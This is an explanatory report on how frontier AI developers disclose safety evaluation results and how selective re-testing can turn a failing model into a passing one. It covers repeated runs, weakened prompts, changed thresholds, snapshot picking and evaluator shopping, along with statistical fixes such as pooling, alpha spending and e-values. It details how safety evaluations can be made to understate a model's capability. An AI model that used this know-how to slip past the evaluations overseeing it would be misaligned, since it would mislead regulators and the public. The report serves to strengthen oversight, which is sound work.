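# Disclosure of internal AI evaluation results to regulators, and how to prevent re-testing until a model passes

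## Safety thresholds and what counts as re-testing until a pass

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, test them for dangerous abilities before release. These tests, or evaluations, might measure how many hacking tasks a model can complete, or how well it resists a user who wants help with a biological weapon. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model. Regulators in the European Union and California have begun to ask for some of this information, but most of what outsiders know comes from the developer's own summary.

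A summary of evaluation results can mislead even if every number in it is correct. A developer that gets an unwelcome result can rerun or change the test and publish only the result it prefers. Readers then can't tell whether the developer kept testing the model until it passed. A pass here means any result that the developer treats as permitting release.

### From test to release

Each developer writes its own rules for release in a document usually called a safety framework. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed. Anthropic describes the original idea as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. That level is the safety threshold, but not every framework sets one. METR,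 a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

OpenAI has one of the more explicit procedures. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can run a whole attack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target.

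No test directly measures whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so OpenAI's staff use automated tests as stand-ins. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand at which the company suspects that the model has reached the capability threshold. Staff test a snapshot, a version of the model saved at one point in training. They often use a variant that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The scores go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed it, a second report describes the safeguards, and the panel can recommend release, demand stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

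So the option to re-test comes up twice in the normal process, and the score alone does not decide the outcome, because the panel also weighs how sound the tests were. There are good reasons for both, but they also create several legitimate-looking ways to get from a bad score to a release.

A safety review can also delay a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review that a model must clear before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back.

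Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more open. It says the company cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it favours a strong written argument for safety over a fixed list of tests. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) also conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, for automated AI research, took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Without a fixed score, a developer has no set number to get under by re-testing, but an outsider also has trouble objecting that the developer switched to an easier test, because nobody knew beforehand which test would count.

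### Two kinds of test, and one convenient direction of error

Most thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, and a model passes these by scoring low. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the usual reasoning. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer holds back or fixes the problem. If it can't, the developer assumes that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The reasoning depends on that assumption, which is only as good as the evaluators' effort to get the model to do the tasks.

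Other tests check safeguards and behaviour, such as whether a filter blocks requests for weapons or whether the model lies or exceeds its instructions. A pass on these tests is a high score. For safeguards, the value of that score depends on how hard testers tried to break them. Anthropic checked this for its biological weapons filters by building an automated system to attack them and comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking the same filters (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

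Weak testing makes a pass more likely both in capability tests, where a low score is a pass, and in safeguards tests, where a high score is a pass. Capability scores stay low when elicitation (the prompting, tools, number of attempts and extra training that draw out a model's full ability) is weak, and safeguards scores stay high when the attacks are weak. Many accidents also lower capability scores, such as a tool crashing, a run stopping early or the model refusing. The effect of elicitation can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one set of software flaws in one test and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

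The two kinds of error also affect the developer differently. When a test wrongly fails a safe model, the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need or loses weeks of sales. When a test wrongly passes a dangerous one, the developer releases on time, and any harm comes later and falls mostly on other people. A developer therefore has much more reason to look for faults in a failing run than in a passing one, even if it is honest. An engineer who finds a real bug in a failing run has done a good job, but nobody has checked the passing run with the same care.

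### A model that fails on Monday and passes on Friday

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a hacking test of 50 tasks and has declared that a model reaches the threshold if it solves 20 or more. The model solves 21 on Monday and 18 on Friday. The developer publicly reports only the second result, stating that the model solved 18 of 50 tasks, below the threshold of 20.

Perhaps nothing changed between the two tests. A model's output is partly random, so its count on the same tasks varies slightly from run to run, and a swing of three is ordinary on a test of this size. If the model's long-run average is 21, Friday's result is a false pass, meaning that the model passed even though its average is above the threshold.

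A model can also falsely pass a re-test because an engineer rewrote the prompt. For example, the old prompt might tell the model to plan its attack and check its work, while the new one is shorter and cheaper to run but leaves those instructions out. The pass won't hold for long after release, since any user can type the missing instructions back in.

The developer may instead have spent the week retraining the model to remove its knowledge of how to write attack code. If Friday's snapshot really is worse at hacking, the pass may be deserved.

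The published sentence is identical in each of these cases. To tell them apart, a reader would need Monday's score, both prompts and the identity of both snapshots. The developer may not know which case applies either, since a real week is likely to involve a newer snapshot, a tidied prompt and some luck. The only way to find out how much of the three-task drop came from the retraining is to run the new snapshot on the old prompt several times, and a company that already has a passing score has little reason to do that.

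### What can change between attempts

Selective re-testing means repeating or adjusting a test until it gives the wanted result, then reporting only that result. A developer that publishes every run has not re-tested selectively, however many runs there were. The invented case involves luck and a weaker test, but a developer can also get the result it wants by moving the threshold, picking among model snapshots or changing the evaluator.

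| What changes | What the developer does | Why the pass misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs the same test on the same snapshot until a good score turns up | The score is luck |
| The test | Alters the prompt, tools, tasks, number of attempts or scoring | The new test brings out less of the same ability, or attacks the same safeguard less hard |
| The threshold | Moves or rewords the line after seeing the score | The model is as dangerous as before |
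| The model | Tries several snapshots and reports the one that passes, or trains a model on the test itself | The released model may be a different snapshot, or may fail on fresh tasks |
| The evaluator | Goes to another outside tester, or publishes only the kinder verdict | The verdict depends on who gave it |

Developers have made several of these changes publicly. Each of the cases below resembles selective re-testing, but none proves that it occurred.

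Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the model autonomy tasks named in its policy with tasks that it said were a stronger test. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of a seriously understated score to be low. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders have only the company's statement to rely on.

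Developers also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that change along with an updated threshold for automated AI research. The same month, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds they set when they knew less, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. A changed threshold is also easier to spot than a changed prompt, because the text is public and Anthropic posts marked-up versions of most revisions. But the public text doesn't show whether the people who changed a threshold already knew the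 model's test score. The law still lets developers set their own thresholds. California requires them to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice, a rulebook that developers can sign, asks them to define measurable levels of risk.

A developer always has many snapshots of a model to choose from, and the score a safety report gives for "the model" belongs to one of them. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to various snapshots over several months, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

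Evaluator shopping is when a developer switches to the tester it expects to be most lenient. Developers do choose their testers. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its safety work from inside the company, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, offer some protection against suppression. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to the announcement quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These terms don't affect which evaluators OpenAI invites next time.

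### When repeating a test is sound

Banning repeat runs of a test would make matters worse, because a single run is a poor measurement. If the developer in the invented case had decided beforehand to run the test ten times and report the average, an average of 21 would be a fail, however many of the runs came out below 20. Pooling many trials into one estimate is good practice as long as the developer fixes the number of trials in advance and counts them all. A cautious developer might go further and act on the highest of the ten scores in a capability test, or the lowest in a safeguards test, since an attacker can also try ten times.

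It is also reasonable to re-run a test that broke, for example because the server went down halfway through, since the score is meaningless. But "broken" can be interpreted loosely, so the developer should be able to describe the fault without mentioning the score, check for the same fault in runs that passed, and keep the faulty run on record.

Re-testing after a real repair is legitimate, and a regulator should want it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a release decision. The second test needs fresh tasks, because retraining may have taught the model to fail or refuse the particular tasks in the first one. It also has to match the repair. If a developer adds a filter and repeats the capability test with the filter on, the model will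 get a low score because of the filter, even though its underlying capabilities haven't changed. The second test should therefore measure whether people can get around the filter.

More testing can also lead to a worse verdict. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI ran additional evaluations and announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra did meet it. This finding went against the company's commercial interest, and its earlier assessment was already public.

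One useful way to judge a repeated test is to ask whether the developer would still have repeated it if the first score had fallen on the other side of the threshold. The answer is clearly yes for ten planned runs, and it should be yes for a rerun after a server crash. It is almost certainly no when a model scores 21 out of 50 on Monday and is tested again on Friday with nothing changed. Outsiders can rarely answer the question from a published report, because the report seldom includes the first score.

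### Regulators and government testers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives their safety reports. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious AI incidents and summaries of some risk assessments under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. OpenAI has a legal-compliance framework that addresses the California law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026), alongside its own Preparedness Framework. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges, so a model that passes under one may not pass under the other.

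The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is more a testing and standards body than a regulator. It evaluates models by agreement with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. It tests frontier models, often before release, researches better ways to test them, and publishes some of its findings, but it has no power to stop a release. Both were called AI safety institutes until 2025, and those names appear in older writing.

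Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for regulators to have the power to block a release, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

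## How repeated runs turn a failing model into a passing one

A model's score varies from run to run, so a developer that reports only its best run needs to be lucky only once. Suppose an unsafe model, one whose true ability is above the safety threshold, has probability p of passing a single run. It fails that run with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the model fails all k runs with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore:

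1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model passes a hacking test of 50 tasks if it solves nine or fewer. An unsafe model that solves 24% of such tasks in the long run would average 12 out of 50, so it ought to fail. But if each task is a separate draw with a 24% chance of success, the binomial formula gives a 0.2066 probability of solving nine or fewer, so the model passes a single run about 21% of the time. The chance of at least one pass is 37% with two runs, 50% with three, and 1 − 0.7934^5, or about 69%, with five.

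Re-running a test increases its false-pass chance proportionally more when the test is good. Five runs raise a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model to 4.9%, almost fivefold. They raise a 21% chance a little more than threefold, though a test that passes an unsafe model that often is poor even when the developer runs it once.

### Fixed tasks leave less room for luck

The 21% figure assumes that every task has the same 24% chance of being solved. In practice, a developer usually runs the same 50 tasks each time, and they differ in difficulty. The model solves some on nearly every attempt and others almost never, and both kinds add little random variation to the score. If the model solves task i with probability p_i, the variance of its score is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) across tasks. For a given average, that sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal, as the binomial formula assumes.

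Suppose the unsafe model always solves eight of the tasks, never solves 34, and has an even chance of solving each of the other eight. It still averages 12, but it now passes only if it solves at most one of the eight uncertain tasks, which has a probability of 9 in 256, or 3.5%. Its chance of passing at least once in five runs is 16%, well below 69%.

Real results show the same pattern. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none, and all the variation came from the other two. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, compared with the four to five implied by the binomial formula. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several coding systems ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One system averaged 34.4% with a standard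 deviation of 1.5 points, compared with a binomial figure of about 2.1. The gap between a system's best and worst runs still ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero didn't eliminate this gap.

Luck affects a model's score more when more of the tasks are at the edge of its ability. *AgentLens* (2026) chose a mid-range model and ran it five times on 32 test cases, and half of the cases had different results across runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an office task and 0.10 on the same task two runs later. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), one coding agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% overall in three rounds on identical tasks.

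Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the noise in a score into two sources. The model's answers vary randomly from run to run, while the choice of questions adds noise that stays the same as long as the developer reuses them. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, the answers account for two thirds of the total variance and the choice of questions for one third. Reusing the same questions therefore makes re-running less dangerous, but it can hide a consistent error. If the 50 tasks happen to be unusually hard for this model, the score will be too low every time, and repeating the test won't reveal it. A publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes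 benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. A safety threshold concerns generalized accuracy, which Executive Gov summarises as the expected score across similar questions, rather than benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions.

Runs can also depend on each other. If a broken tool lowers the score in all five runs, the developer has in effect had one try, and the formula overstates the chance that luck alone produces a pass. No matter how the runs are related, the chance of at least one false pass can't exceed k times p.

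Repetition alone therefore mostly helps models that score just above the threshold. A model far above it will almost never pass by luck on a fixed set of tasks, so a developer that wanted a pass would have to change the test or the model.

### What a regulator can infer from one pass

Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be the unsafe one, with a true success rate of 24%, or a safe one, with a true rate of 12%. The safe model passes a single run 92.9% of the time and the unsafe one 20.7%. If the test was run only once, a pass is therefore 4.5 times as probable from the safe model as from the unsafe one (this number is called the likelihood ratio). After a pass, the regulator should put the chance that the model is safe at 82%.

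If the developer ran the test five times and reported one pass, the safe model is practically certain to have passed at least once, but the unsafe model would have done so 69% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, and the regulator should put the probability that the model is safe at 59%, not 82%.

| Runs to choose from | Unsafe model passes at least once | Safe model passes at least once | Evidence for "safe" |
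|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 92.9% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 37.0% | 99.5% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | over 99.9% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 68.6% | over 99.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 90.1% | over 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 |

Suppose the developer instead discloses all five results, one pass and four fails. The unsafe model produces that record 41% of the time. The safe model fails only 7% of its runs, so it produces the same record about 0.012% of the time. The evidence now favours "unsafe" by about 3,500 to 1, whereas the pass alone favoured "safe".

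The 3,500 is at best a rough figure. A scoring bug that credited the safe model with tasks it hadn't solved could cause four fails at once, and a model with a true rate of 18% would fit the record far better than the safe model. But no plausible correction would bring the result back to 1.5 to 1 in favour of "safe".

The exact score matters too. A score of nine is a pass, but the unsafe model gets exactly nine more often than the safe one (8.6% of runs against 6.8%), so a nine gives a regulator slight evidence that the model is unsafe. When the unsafe model passes, it usually passes narrowly, scoring eight or nine about 70% of the time, compared with 19% for the safe model.

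Hidden runs also hurt developers that run the test only once. If a regulator believes that half of all developers run the test once and half report the best of five runs, every reported pass is worth about 2.2 to 1 as evidence, even when the company ran the test once. That company's pass counts for the full 4.5 to 1 only if it can prove there were no other runs.

When harms are rare, a pass is weak evidence even from a single run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a known rate of harmful answers would produce none on a safety benchmark. A model that gives one harmful answer in 1,000 would produce none on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73% of the time. If a developer could try five fresh sets of that size and report the best, it would have a result with no harmful answers 99.9% of the time. At a rate of one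 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and most of the public benchmarks in Kaur's comparison have at least that many. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but many benchmarks consist of paraphrases of a few templates, so their effective size is smaller than their prompt count.

### Pooling the runs, and choosing when to stop

The simplest fix is to count the results of every run. A developer that runs the 50 tasks five times has 250 results, and if the pass mark stays at 18%, the model passes only if it solves no more than 45 in total. Under the binomial assumption, the unsafe model now passes about 1.4% of the time, down from 21% for a single run, and the safe model wrongly fails about 0.2% of the time, down from 7%. An honest developer with a safe model therefore has good reason to want the runs pooled.

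Pooling works only for runs of the same test on the same snapshot. It also reveals failures that a single run misses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a small open model on the StrongREJECT prompts without a safety prompt. The number of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 36 of 313 with five answers per prompt to 57 with 25, although the share of all answers that were harmful stayed close to 6%.

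However, asking one question five times reduces uncertainty less than asking five different questions. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, repeating the questions can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Evaluators often ignore this. Miller found that the usual formula understated the uncertainty by up to a factor of three on a reading test with many questions about each passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing the same year estimated that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

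Even if a developer pools every run, it can still bias the result, deliberately or not, by using the scores to decide when to stop, which is called optional stopping. Suppose it checks the pooled score after each run and stops as soon as that score is at or below 18%. The unsafe model then passes about 24% of the time instead of 1.4%, because it has a 20.7% chance of passing on the first run and another chance after each later run. Standard error calculations assume that the number of runs doesn't depend on the results, so a developer that pools has to write down the number of runs before the first one.

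The number of runs to write down depends on how close the model might be to the threshold. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that it takes about nine runs of 500 tasks to detect a real difference of two points, and about 36 to detect one point. Those numbers are for coding tests, but halving the difference will roughly quadruple the number of runs needed on any test of this kind.

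### Picking the best of several versions

A developer can also test several versions of a model once each and release the one with the best (lowest) score. If five snapshots all have a true rate of 24%, the lowest score will be 8.6 on average. The developer can then report a comfortable pass for that snapshot, even though its expected score on a retest is still 12.

The best-documented case comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there before launching Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In that paper's simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the top score by about 50 points.

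Snapshots of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so reporting only the best one inflates the score less than it would if they were independent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Because an outsider knows neither the number of variants nor their similarity, the paper also calculates how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. A regulator could do the same for a reported pass. In the running example, three hidden runs are enough to cut the pass's value as evidence to 2 to 1.

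Choosing the best snapshot is sensible engineering, and the chosen one may be safer than the others. The problem is using the same score both to choose the snapshot and as evidence of its safety. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen snapshot on fresh tasks in a confirmatory run, which it declares beforehand as the one that will count.

A developer that wants to keep the best of several scores can correct for the number of attempts. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false pass by the number of attempts. To keep the overall chance below 5% across five attempts, each attempt is allowed a 1% chance, which on the 50-task test means lowering the pass mark from nine to four. The unsafe model then passes at least once in five attempts 1.7% of the time, and the safe model does so 79% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the same five runs are pooled. The correction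 loses information because it discards four of the five scores, so it is better suited to testing five different snapshots than to testing one snapshot five times.

Correction also requires an accurate count, and people disagree about what to count. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its correction to every comparison the user ran, not just those the user wants to report, but it can't count tests the user never entered. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in AI-assisted science, concedes that the effective number of analyses someone tried has no unique value, and adds that an author who discloses many may fare worse than a rival who doesn't disclose theirs. Companies also use different units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares near-zero results that several developers reported. OpenAI's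 came from repeated tries at one task, Anthropic's from tasks with 30 tries each, and Google's from tasks with between 5 and 30 tries depending on difficulty. At a minimum, readers need evaluation reports to state the attempts and retries, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends.

### Error budgets and bets

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs if the first two already settle the matter. Alpha spending, a method from clinical trials, lets a tester check the results early, but each check uses up part of alpha, the total chance of a false pass that the tester will accept. The tester decides beforehand how much to use at each check.

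One simple schedule halves the allowance with each run. With a total of 5%, the first run gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and the sum stays below 5% however many runs follow. On the 50-task test, if the developer judges each run separately, the pass marks for the first six runs are 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The developer can run the test as often as it likes, but by the sixteenth run even a score of zero wouldn't be enough to pass, so it has nothing to gain by continuing. The schedule depends on an accurate count of runs, because a developer that doesn't report its first four runs can use the more generous marks again.

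The same arithmetic applies when a company repeatedly repairs a failing model and resubmits it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares three ways to handle repeated certification of a deployed system. Giving every new attempt the full allowance, which deVadoss describes as the current practice, leads to the formula at the start of this section, and the chance of at least one false pass tends to one. Halving the allowance with each attempt limits that chance but eventually prevents good systems from passing too. The third way, alpha-investing, lets a tester earn back some of the allowance with each success. It limits the share of passes that are false but doesn't aim to prevent every false pass. The comparison rests on synthetic data, and which guarantee a regulator should want depends on the harm. Limiting the share of false passes seems reasonable for customer service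 software, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, where one false pass could be too many.

A newer family of methods, based on e-values, lets the tester stop testing at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

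Here the hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, meaning its true solve rate is 24% or more, and the developer has to win money by betting against it. The developer starts with a stake of 1 unit. Each solved task multiplies the stake by 0.12/0.24, halving it, and each unsolved task multiplies it by 0.88/0.76, raising it by about 16%. If the true rate is 24%, the gains and losses cancel out on average. A run with six solved tasks, typical of the safe model, multiplies the stake by about 9.9, and a second such run takes it to about 98. A run with 12 solved tasks, typical of the unsafe model, cuts the original stake to 0.064.

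The model passes once the stake reaches 20. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that if the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the developer plays and however it decides when to stop. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this guarantee needs neither an alpha-spending schedule nor a promise about the number of runs. The developer can run the test again after a bad result, but it starts with the reduced stake. After one run with 12 solved, passing on the next run would require no more than one solved. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, lacks this protection because repeated checking makes a low value increasingly likely by chance.

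This bet multiplies together the likelihood ratios from the regulator's calculation, task by task. Bayesian statisticians have long held that such evidence means the same whatever made the tester stop, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) builds a method for evaluating language models on that principle. It depends on assumptions that a developer can break, for example by choosing the next tasks based on earlier answers or by letting the model change during the test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites work showing that only under certain conditions does the stopping rule not affect Bayesian measures of evidence. On a fixed set of tasks, it is sensible to count the stake only after complete runs, because a developer that put the hardest tasks first could otherwise stop halfway with a large but meaningless gain.

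Some e-value methods allow more freedom than this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents one for audits in which the tester picks each new question after seeing the last answer, as people do when they try to break a safeguard. But every run must be included, because a developer can inflate any e-value by leaving out the bets it lost. The bet also has to be set before the test, and a badly chosen one may never produce strong evidence of safety, even for a safe model.

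### Test sets wear out

The fixes so far correct for luck, but they don't help when the developer learns from the test. If the developer retrains the model and then repeats the same 50 tasks, the low score may hold only for those tasks, and pooling more runs of them will just confirm that score.

A developer can gradually fit a safeguard to a test without training directly on its tasks. If the developer tries 30 small changes and keeps each one that improves the score, it will keep some that were merely lucky on those prompts. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. It is harder to correct for than a list of separate attempts because the developer would have chosen different changes if the early scores had been different. Yang and Chen exclude it from their guarantee for that reason.

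Two papers from 2015 offered ways to keep a test set reliable through repeated use. In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that a contestant in a machine learning competition could climb the leaderboard without learning anything, by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that happened to score well and combining them. They proposed announcing a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, so that contestants can't see small lucky gains and build on them. In *The reusable holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues put a filter between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a result from other data, and the filter confirms it if the held-out data roughly agree. If they don't, the filter returns the held-out result with a little random noise added. It can do this only a limited number of times before the test set is used up.

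Both methods limit how much the developer learns from each test, so they only work if the developer can't see the tasks. A developer that holds its own test set can look at every answer, and must then be tested on new tasks. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, mainly because models may have seen public ones in training. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that uses datasets developers can't access, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. Keeping the data secret stops developers from training on it. But if they can submit as many versions as they like and see an exact score each time, they can still tune their models to the test and make its results unreliable, though more slowly than if they had the data.

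## How changing the test, the model or the scoring changes the result

Re-running an unchanged test mostly helps a model that already scores close to the threshold. Changing the test, the model or the scoring can move a result much further, and almost every such change also has a legitimate use. The examples in this section come from developers and outside testers who published what they changed. They show how much a result depends on unavoidable choices, but they aren't evidence that anyone cheated.

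### Prompts and tools

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models weren't yet very good at exploiting software flaws. The tests gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's security research team, thought this was unrealistically hard and redid two parts of the test with their own software, Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The table gives average scores on the part about buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write data past the space reserved for it. A full solution scores 1.

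| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 on a single attempt (the 71% mentioned earlier) and 1.00 with 20 attempts. Most of the gain came from the new setup rather than the extra attempts, since the model scored only 0.20 with Meta's prompt and 20 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, the two models looked equally weak, so anyone relying on that test would have missed that GPT-4 Turbo could solve all the tasks.

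Small changes to a prompt's wording can also affect the score. Naptime's prompt, like Meta's, didn't include an instruction to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

A developer can have good reasons to change prompts and tools, since a setup that suits one model may limit the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the software around the model condensed its earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. But if the setup and the model change together, it is hard to tell which one changed the score. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) notes that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was by then doing significantly better on hacking tests than Google had first reported. Google thought this was probably due to both further training and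 better software around the model.

Testing at least one model on both the old and new setups helps separate the effect of changing the setup from the effect of changing the model. METR did something similar when it enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software. It announced the change and re-tested models on the new setup. For a safety test, the record would need to include the exact prompt, tools and model snapshot for every run, including the runs that tested the same model on both setups.

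### Attempts per task

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on one attempt has a 41% chance with five attempts and a 72% chance with 12. On a dangerous-capability test, extra attempts of this kind make it harder to pass, so a developer that wanted a pass would cut them. (Repeating the whole test and keeping the lowest score has the opposite effect.)

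The number of attempts differs between companies and between tests. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, found that Anthropic reported results with five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI used 12 on hacking challenges, and Google used between 10 and 50 on its hacking tests. With 50 attempts, the model in the example would almost certainly solve the task.

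Google tests AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a human practitioner several hours. A score of 1 means that the model matched a good human-written solution. Google first reported an average of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025 it recalculated the figure for the same snapshot of the model using METR's method, which gives credit for the best of several attempts, and the average rose to 0.73. It still concluded that the model had not reached either of Google's thresholds for AI research.

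Whether 0.15 or 0.73 is the more realistic score depends on whether a user could tell a good attempt from a bad one. Someone trying to speed up a training program can time each version and keep the fastest, and a hacker can see whether an attack worked, so the best of many attempts is a realistic measure for them. Someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether one answer was right, so a single attempt is closer to what they would get.

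Changing the computing budget for each attempt also changes the result. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still improving at the highest budget. On another part of Meta's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from about 0.6 to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand allowed 32 steps per attempt instead of 16.

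If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester has measured what the model does on that budget, not the most it can do. OpenAI recommends that reports say so and consider the expected cost of each successful solution, because a low success rate may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. It also warns that an excessive budget can exaggerate the threat in a safeguards test. A useful record would therefore give the score at several budgets and numbers of attempts. If it gives only one score, a reader can't tell whether the developer stopped there because the score was about to cross the threshold.

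### Dropped and repaired tasks

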